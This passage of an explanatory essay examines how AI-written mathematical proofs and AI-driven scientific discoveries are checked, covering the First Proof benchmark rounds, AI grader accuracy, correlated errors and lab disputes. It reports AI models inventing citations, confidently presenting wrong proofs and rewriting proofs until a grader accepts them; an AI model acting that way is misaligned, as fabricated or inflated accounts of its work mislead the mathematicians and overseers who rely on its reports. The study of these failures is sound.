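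Simple miscalculations also still occur. On a problem about four-dimensional boxes, Momus stated two false inequalities. Neither can hold at every scale, because if you enlarge both boxes by a factor c, the left sides grow as c⁴ and the right sides as c⁵.

Some solutions answer a different question from the one posed, as many of the answers to Erdős's problems did. In First Proof's trial round, one problem required a random process that settles into a given distribution but isn't defined using that distribution. An AI model answered with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which uses the distribution to define the process.

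False citations can be blatant. For the problem about boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such statement.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, add a subtler kind of error, in which every local step is right but the steps don't fit together. For example, you can paint one side of any short piece of a Möbius band red and the other side blue, but you can't do this consistently for the whole band. In the trial round, a model correctly showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the separate smoothings were compatible.

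Unsupported claims seem to be more common than slips in arithmetic. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a system for checking AI reasoning that classified 60% of the 4,547 faults it recorded as hidden premises, invented citations or circular reasoning. Nobody independently confirmed that each fault was real. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model from 2025, and found an unjustified key claim in every one. In one proof, the model introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found no citation in the eight proofs that they could confirm as invented, so checking the references would have missed the unjustified claims.

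### The First Proof tests

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research for a trial round in February 2026, and kept the answers secret for a week. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own tests, leading public models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought that at least five, and later six, of the proofs from its unreleased model were probably right. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did not grade the answers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was often unclear how much people had helped.

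The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from ten fields, each with a solution of at most eight pages. Several public models had failed to solve any of them in preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit. Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to write, criticise and revise an answer. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

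This produced 39 solutions, because server errors prevented ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name to hide its origin and recruited 30 specialists as referees, three per problem. Two or three referees read each solution at a meeting at Harvard in early June, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that only matters of style remained. A solution with a mathematical error received "minor revisions" if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a further check, and "major revisions" otherwise. "Reject" was for strategies that nobody could clearly salvage. A correct solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however badly written.

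| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one in the top two categories. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" because some answers were close to the passing line, and notes that the referees had two days for work that normally takes half a year or more. Momus's developers reported that a technical fault had corrupted at least four calls to the underlying model, so it probably did worse than it should have.

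The referees found that the solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones only briefly. One proof included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Problem 3 shows the pattern. It concerns independent events that each happen with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, for any set of weights, the total weight of the events that happen is at least p with probability at least p. Three equal weights rule out p = 0.4. The total reaches 0.4 only if two or more of the events happen, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

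Proving that the inequality holds for small p is harder than showing where it fails, and the mathematicians who set the problem had managed it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The UCLA system and ChatGPT both produced claimed proofs for every p up to 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas attributed to published sources, but none of those sources seems to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would imply a form of an open conjecture. The two systems share an underlying model, which probably explains why they went wrong in the same place. ProofCouncil proved a narrower result, that the inequality holds for p = 1/k and for a new family of values, p = 2/k with k at least 6. Its proof passed with minor revisions.

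This pattern fits the formula badly. Suppose each solution had 200 steps. An error rate of about 0.4% per step would account for 17 passes out of 39. The formula would then predict a 19% pass rate for proofs twice as long. But if nearly all the risk lies in one or two hard steps, the number of hard steps matters much more than the length of the proof. Adding 200 routine steps would barely change the pass rate, whereas adding a second, equally risky step to a proof with one hard step would reduce it to 19%.

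Five of the 19 rejected solutions were openly presented as incomplete, and ProofCouncil's answer to the problem about boxes made real progress before it stopped. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that the systems lacked one more unexpected idea on some of the three unsolved problems, and that on others they had the right overall plan but could not work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature, but not necessarily harder.

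Citations were poor even where the mathematics was right. The referees flagged missing or wrong references in 24 of the 39 solutions, including nine of ChatGPT's ten. Several correct solutions to the Möbius problem closely followed Schwartz's paper, even using the same labels in their arguments, without properly crediting it. ProofCouncil's solution to the problem on random processes was the most impressive exception to the general pattern. It took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees judged it essentially flawless.

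### The third batch

Four months later the best systems did much better. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round, which used ten new problems whose human solutions were at most 12 pages long. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which system had written each solution. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above.

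ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. First Proof counts this as an improvement of two problems for each, presumably because it credits ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors in June. The costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists the scores of the other three entrants. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems, and Siege, an Anthropic harness based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

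The negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer scores 0, a system with probability p of being right will score 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Siege declined five of the problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Five answers with three right may be more useful to someone who wants to use the results than ten confident answers with three right.

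The same paper describes a later run of its own software on these problems, which reached nine of the ten answers. The software did not solve one problem within the time limit. With more time, another call to the same AI model corrected the statement the software had been trying to prove by induction, and the software then found a solution. A different language model compared the final statements with the published answers but did not review the proofs, so this result is weaker evidence than the referees' scores.

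The problems differed between rounds, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. But success rose even though the human solutions could be 50% longer than in June. Writing and attribution improved less. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

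### Errors in papers by people

People make most of the same mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. They chose papers known to contain errors, so the collection can't show how common errors are. First Proof did not grade its human solutions on the same scale as the AI ones. A single specialist refereed each human solution in advance, and the contributors revised some in response.

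Famous human errors also tend to occur at the hardest step. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood noticed that two of Kempe's recolourings, each valid alone, could interfere with each other. The theorem was still true, and Heawood used the valid part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, had a gap at a crucial point, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to get around.

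AI proofs seem to differ from human proofs more in how they present a weak point. A mathematician who finds a step difficult usually spends more space on it, which helps the reader see where to check. The solutions in the second batch often spent less space on the difficult steps. AI proofs can also invent a theorem and attribute it to the person who set the problem, which people seldom do.

### Which errors a formal proof excludes

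A formal proof removes most of these errors because the kernel checks every step. In Lean, an author can't write "standard arguments" in place of a proof, and can skip a step only by leaving a visible placeholder or assuming the missing result. In the olympiad example, a proof that S doesn't contain both d and −d has a different type from a proof that its non-zero elements have the same sign, so Lean would reject the substitution. To cancel x from both sides of x² = x, an author must prove that x is not zero. Lean also rejects circular arguments, miscalculations and references to theorems that don't exist.

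The October release slightly supports this. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and all three withdrawn papers came from the group without one, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Three papers are weak evidence, because even if Lean proofs made no difference, all three would come from the other 58% about one time in five.

Misread problems, false assumptions and uncredited work can survive formalization, as in the cases described earlier. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems.

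The prose version may also contain errors that the formal proof does not. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case the kernel has checked only the Lean proof, and the argument in the paper could still contain any of the errors described above.

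## How well human referees and AI graders find errors

Most claims still come without a formal proof, so a human referee or a grader (an AI model that judges whether a proof is correct) has to read the argument. Both miss errors and sometimes object to correct steps, so the value of their approval depends on how often they make these mistakes.

### Precision, recall and base rates

Precision and recall measure how well a referee finds errors. Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that the referee reports. If a paper has twelve errors and a referee reports ten, but only six of the reported errors are real, the precision is 60% and the recall is 50%.

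The same measures apply to a grader that sorts proofs into correct and incorrect. The precision of its acceptances is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. This depends heavily on the base rate, the share of submitted proofs that are correct.

Suppose a grader gives the correct verdict on 90% of right proofs and 90% of wrong ones, and 6.5% of the candidates are right, as with Aletheia's answers to Erdős's problems. Out of 100,000 candidates, the numbers are:

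| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 6,500 | 93,500 | 6.5% |
| Accepted by one grader | 5,850 | 9,350 | 38% |
| Accepted by two independent graders | 5,265 | 935 | 85% |

The first grader accepts a tenth of the wrong candidates, but wrong candidates outnumber right ones by 14 to 1, so most of what it accepts is wrong. If a second grader, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, must also accept each proof, 85% of the accepted proofs are right, although the two graders together reject 19% of the right proofs. If half the candidates were right, 90% of the proofs accepted by a single grader would be right. The same grader's acceptances therefore become more reliable as the systems that write proofs improve.

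A stricter grader can be reliable even when few of the proofs it checks are correct. QED, a system by An and colleagues, accepted 17 proofs, and specialists confirmed all of them. If the 197 candidates it rejected were all wrong, its checkers probably accept fewer than 1.5% of wrong proofs. But the candidates came from only 18 research projects, and many were presumably repeated attempts at the same problem, so they amount to fewer than 197 separate tests. The specialists did not review the rejected proofs, so the share of correct proofs that QED accepts (its recall) is unknown.

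### Checking a proof block by block

Language models tend to become less reliable as the text they read gets longer, which makes it hard for a grader to check a long proof in one go. Barkallah and colleagues deal with this by pseudo-formalization, which gives a proof the structure of a Lean file but keeps it in ordinary language. They then check each part separately, which they call block verification. The whole procedure has four steps:

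1. **Rewriting.** A language model splits the proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. The model also records which modules use which others, without loops, and which assumptions a module takes over from the section around it. Its instructions forbid it to repair the proof, and a separate call can compare each module with the original.
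2. **Checking.** The model examines each module in a call of its own. It sees the module's premises and the conclusions of any modules it uses, assumes that those conclusions are true, and decides whether the argument proves what it should.
3. **Combining.** Another call reads all the reports, sets aside typos and other trivial objections, and reaches a verdict at the level of strictness the user has chosen.
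4. **Repeating.** The procedure runs several times, and the proof fails if any run objects.

Because the dependencies between modules contain no loops, checking the modules one at a time is enough in principle. Lean's kernel works through a file in the same way, but this method uses a language model to judge each module, and the model can be wrong. The method does, however, work in fields where Lean lacks the necessary definitions. Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if the modules are short and not deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check stays below a fixed limit, however long the proof is.

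One study compared block verification with an ordinary grader that reads the whole proof at once. It tested them on three benchmarks, using the same AI model for both methods within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Contents | Ordinary grader | Block verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI proofs for 80 competition problems, with each of 1,860 steps marked right or wrong | Finds about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs | Finds about as many, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof |
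| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | Misses roughly 40% of the errors in eight runs | Misses somewhat fewer, with fewer false alarms |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI proofs from First Proof's second batch, with 24 errors found by referees | 54% recall and 76% precision in one run | 66% recall and 77% precision in one run |

Block verification did better overall on all three, but on the First Proof solutions it led by only about three errors out of 24. That benchmark also leaves out every solution the referees disagreed on, so its errors may be clearer than most. In the research papers, some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the authors never noticed or never mentioned.

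The improvement seems to come more from the rewriting than from the splitting. Barkallah and colleagues skipped the rewriting and had the model judge each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution in view. This took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the ordinary grader found in one call. But a single call that graded the whole rewritten proof did better than the ordinary grader. The combining step also matters, since the results were worse than the ordinary grader's when the model had to treat every objection as correct.

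Extra runs of the procedure on the First Proof solutions raised recall only from 66% to 71%. If each run had missed errors independently, a second run alone would have raised recall to 1 − 0.34² ≈ 88%. The runs mostly missed the same errors because they shared a model and a single rewritten version of each proof.

### How AI graders compare with experts

Many developers simply ask a model to read a proof and give it a mark. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, tested how well such marks agree with those of human experts at university level. (The benchmark has no connection with An's QED.) Five AI models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven AI graders then marked the same proofs, including these three:

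| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to theirs, partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It passed some flawed proofs, but it also failed 12.3% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader overall, and its marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts', where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its overall pass rate implies that it failed about 9% of the sound proofs. If it made mistakes at the same rates on a set of proofs in which only 6.5% were right, just 14% of the proofs it accepted would be right. The graders date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

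The graders' mistakes varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked more harshly than the experts, who accept standard steps without a full derivation. Llama and Qwen also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter, more detailed marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

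Experts disagree with one another, so no grader could match them all. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two people give each of 48 solutions a mark out of 7. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the two people agreed with each other.

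In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that an AI grader had accepted. They confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs.

### What human referees miss

Researchers can measure how many errors referees miss by planting errors in papers, since nobody knows how many a typical paper contains. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper. Short training packages had little effect, and the average was 3.0 by the third paper. In all three papers, the error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, and a second reviewer who finds the same error as the first adds little.

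Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gave AI systems a similar test, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The results cannot be compared directly with those of the BMJ's reviewers because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and a combined list of the systems' findings would include every system's false alarms.

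The evidence on mathematical referees is less direct. Mathematics journals usually send a paper to a single referee, and studies indicate that referees don't check papers line by line. Referees in economic theory may be no more thorough, since *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports from its author's experience that few of them read the proofs.

Even the most selective journals print false statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized statements from 50 papers and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the results. In seven of the papers, the printed theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists had probably supplied them without noticing. The audits also found mistakes people made in formalizing another 11 papers, so AI graders can catch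 errors that careful human readers miss.

In a much larger survey, *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated checker on more than 65,000 mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. These rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how often the checker raises false alarms. Suppose 5% of papers contain a serious error, and a checker finds them all but also flags 5% of the sound papers. It would then flag nearly 10% of all papers, and almost half of those would be sound.

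Mathematicians don't always agree on whether an argument is a proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. But such disagreement may be unusual. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on the typical ones, but disagreement about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer.

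Referees have also relied on warning signs that AI proofs may lack. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians with poor intuition also tend to make superficial mistakes, which make a reader suspicious before checking the details. An AI system can write a fluent, well-formatted proof even when the argument fails.

### When agreement among graders is evidence

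The 85% in the worked example assumed that the two graders make independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for AI graders that choose the better of two answers to a question. They used the correlation between graders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the graders always err on the same items. For n graders with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent graders that would provide the same amount of statistical information is

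n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten graders built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent graders. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

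Hossain and colleagues did not test proofs, but their correlations show how much the worked example depends on independence. Two graders that each accept 10% of wrong proofs will both accept a given wrong proof with probability 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. If their errors on right proofs have the same correlation, the results at a base rate of 6.5% are:

| Correlation of errors | Wrong proofs that both accept | Share of jointly accepted proofs that are right |
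|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 85% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 67% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 38% |

Language models are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, which may give them the same blind spots. Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually more accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 for three models from Google.

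Weaker models are more independent of the leading ones, but they make more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent graders to 3.8. Yet the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single grader can beat a panel, because redundant votes from weaker graders dilute its verdict.

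Graders' agreement that a proof is right is strong evidence only if at least one of them would probably have rejected it had it been wrong. The best way to find out is to give them proofs with known errors and count how often they all accept one. It also helps if they work in different ways. For example, one could compare the citations with their sources, another could look for counterexamples, and a specialist could reconstruct the hardest step. An and colleagues found that a model often missed subtle mistakes in its own proofs when it checked them in a separate call. They then gave the checkers narrower tasks. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 17 confirmed proofs, so narrower tasks may help even when the model is the same.

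Agreement among graders is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the graders are repeated runs of one model, or if they all read the same damaged text. It is also weaker evidence if a system keeps rewriting a proof until a grader accepts it. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, it has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong versions.

A reader can check a grader's objection to a proof. The grader can point to a particular step, and if it gives a valid counterexample, that step is wrong no matter how many other graders accepted the proof. This is a good reason to investigate every objection, as block verification does, instead of taking a majority vote. But objections can be mistaken too. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results. In the main results, they found no substantive error that had been confirmed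 and had survived further scrutiny.

### Kac's walk

*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, August 2026) describes unusually frankly how it was checked. The paper studies a way of producing a random rotation of n-dimensional space. Each step picks two coordinate axes at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. The problem is how many steps it takes for the combined rotation to be almost uniformly random.

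A rotation of n-dimensional space has n(n − 1)/2 independent parameters, and each step supplies only one random angle, so at least n(n − 1)/2 steps are necessary. Earlier in 2026, Pillai and Smith proved that some multiple of n² log n steps is enough. Liu's paper removes the logarithm, which would mean the number of steps needed grows like n².

Liu developed the proof, which runs to more than 80 pages, with GPT-5.6 Sol in about three days and spent another day repairing and auditing it. AI agents searched for counterexamples to the intermediate claims, and Liu removed several that turned out to be false. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu checked the statement of the theorem, the overall structure and the main reductions, but had not finished checking the long technical derivations line by line. The paper therefore calls itself a "preliminary proof report". It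 treats agreement among AI agents as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself".

That is a reasonable description of what the audits can establish. The first audits used the same model that wrote the proof, and Claude may share some of that model's blind spots. Still, the audits did find false claims, and a specialist's time is better spent on a proof that has survived them than on an unaudited draft. Even a completed human check would not settle the matter at once. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) observes that publication in a refereed journal is often only the first step towards acceptance, which comes when a result holds up over time and other mathematicians use it. Liu's paper lists what each part of the proof depends on, so a specialist can see where to start, and Liu promises to record corrections and the progress of the human check in later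 versions.

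## Checking discoveries about the physical world

No experiment can prove a claim about nature, so scientists gather several kinds of evidence for it. They predict a result, run an experiment that could contradict it, have others repeat the experiment, and try to rule out other explanations.

### Predictions, replications and rival explanations

Predicting the result matters because patterns are easy to find in data you have already seen. Suppose a researcher compares two groups that don't really differ, using 20 unrelated measurements that each have a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. The chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A researcher who names a single measurement beforehand has only a 5% chance of being misled.

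Replication catches accidents of this sort, as well as mistakes peculiar to one laboratory. It can't reveal that everyone has misunderstood a real effect, which takes an experiment that tests the claim against rival explanations. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment by Kamal and colleagues, who studied neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. Activating these neurons cools the mouse and protects its brain from injury, but the protection might have nothing to do with temperature. To test this, they activated the neurons in two groups of mice, let one group cool to about 22 °C and kept the other at 36 °C. Only the cooled mice had significantly smaller brain injuries than the control group, so the protection seems to depend on the cold.

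### When an experiment fails

An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. It also relies on assumptions, for example that the instruments work, the samples are pure and the earlier papers are right. If H is the hypothesis and A₁, …, Aₙ are the assumptions, the prediction O follows only from all of them together:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O doesn't happen, at least one item on the left is false, but we can't deduce which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. Philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

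The company Molecule.one ran into the problem in October 2026, when it used Google's model Gemini 4 Argon and its own software, Maria, to look for a new chemical reaction. The reaction was supposed to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026), the AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists then checked and adjusted the plan. The first experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. The experiments could also have failed if the idea behind the reaction had been wrong. One experiment without one of these materials succeeded. After the team replaced that material and changed the conditions, the reaction worked in 37 of 96 attempts.

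How much a failure should count against a hypothesis depends on how far you trust the assumptions. Suppose the chemists gave the reaction a 50% chance of working in principle and were independently 95% sure of everything else in the plan. After a failure, the chance that the reaction works would be

(0.5 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. If they were only 30% sure of the rest of the plan, the chance would fall no further than 41%. Laboratories therefore run controls, such as a familiar reaction on the same equipment, to increase their confidence in the assumptions. But a familiar reaction would not have revealed that the new starting materials were incompatible. The chemists had to vary the ingredients to find that out.

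AI systems are especially exposed to this problem when they work with data and papers that other people produced. If someone has mislabelled the samples, a system can analyse them correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues built Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data sets, and found that its results in early runs depended on how people had prepared the data. Nobody can list every assumption behind an experiment the way Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem.

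### One thousand hypotheses

AI systems can generate hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, and most of those hypotheses may be false. Suppose a system generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a test detects 80% of true effects (its power) with a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, the test will return 10 × 0.8 = 8 true positives and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones, so only about 14% of the positives are true. The same problem arises when graders check proofs and few of the proofs are correct.

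There are several ways to improve on this:

| Procedure | Number of tests | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,000 once | 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Lower the false-positive rate to 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Select 100 before testing | 100 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 58% |
| Test all 1,000, then repeat each positive | 1,058 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
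| Select 100, then repeat each positive | 111 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 96% |

The stricter test loses true effects because, with the same amount of data, its power falls to about 50%. The selection in the table keeps eight of the ten true hypotheses and 92 of the 990 false ones, which raises the share of true hypotheses from 1% to 8% before any experiment. Selecting and then repeating gives by far the most reliable list and needs about a ninth of the tests, but it loses half of the true hypotheses.

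These gains depend on the tests being independent. If someone picks the most promising hypotheses from a data set and then tests them on the same data, the chance patterns that made a hypothesis look promising will also seem to confirm it. A replication can also share a flaw with the original experiment. Suppose a contaminated chemical causes one in five of the false positives, and the second laboratory buys from the same supplier. About 12 false positives would then survive replication instead of 2.5, and the share of surviving results that are true would fall from 72% to 35%.

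Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology faced this kind of choice in a study of brewer's yeast. Their system combined about 60,000 known relationships with measurements of the yeast's chemistry. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that this produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. If all of them were false, testing them at the 5% level would produce about 97 false positives. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids. Testing fewer hypotheses reduces the number of false positives, but it raises the share of positives that are true only if the selected hypotheses were more likely to be true than the rest. Robots did much of the laboratory work, and one finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates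 new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) presents the study as a step towards discovery with minimal human intervention, although people still set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Materials science has many untested predictions. Google DeepMind's system GNoME has predicted 380,000 stable crystals, but people must still make and test the promising ones, as Kohli (2026) acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, set out to speed up this work. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

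For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other models compared the resulting pattern with patterns calculated for known and predicted crystals. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm proposed a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets.

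The dispute that followed was mostly about whether the atoms in these compounds are ordered. In a crystal made of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the two metals can occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement (ordered) or share the same positions at random (disordered). The databases list only ordered versions, because the standard calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. But many real compounds are disordered, and chemists may have known the disordered version for decades.

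Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found at least one serious fault in 35 of the 36 samples classed as full successes:

- In 24 samples, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known.
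- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to rely on.
- In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one.
- In three, the compound was correctly identified but already in the literature.

X-rays could settle the question for some of these compounds and not for others. Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ would produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21°. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak, so it was almost certainly a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony have nearly the same number. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with a disordered compound reported in the 1980s and some leftover tin oxide, so the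 pattern was no evidence for a new material. (The compound is a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated analysis was at "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab team, had already replied that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He also posted further data to support the original identifications.

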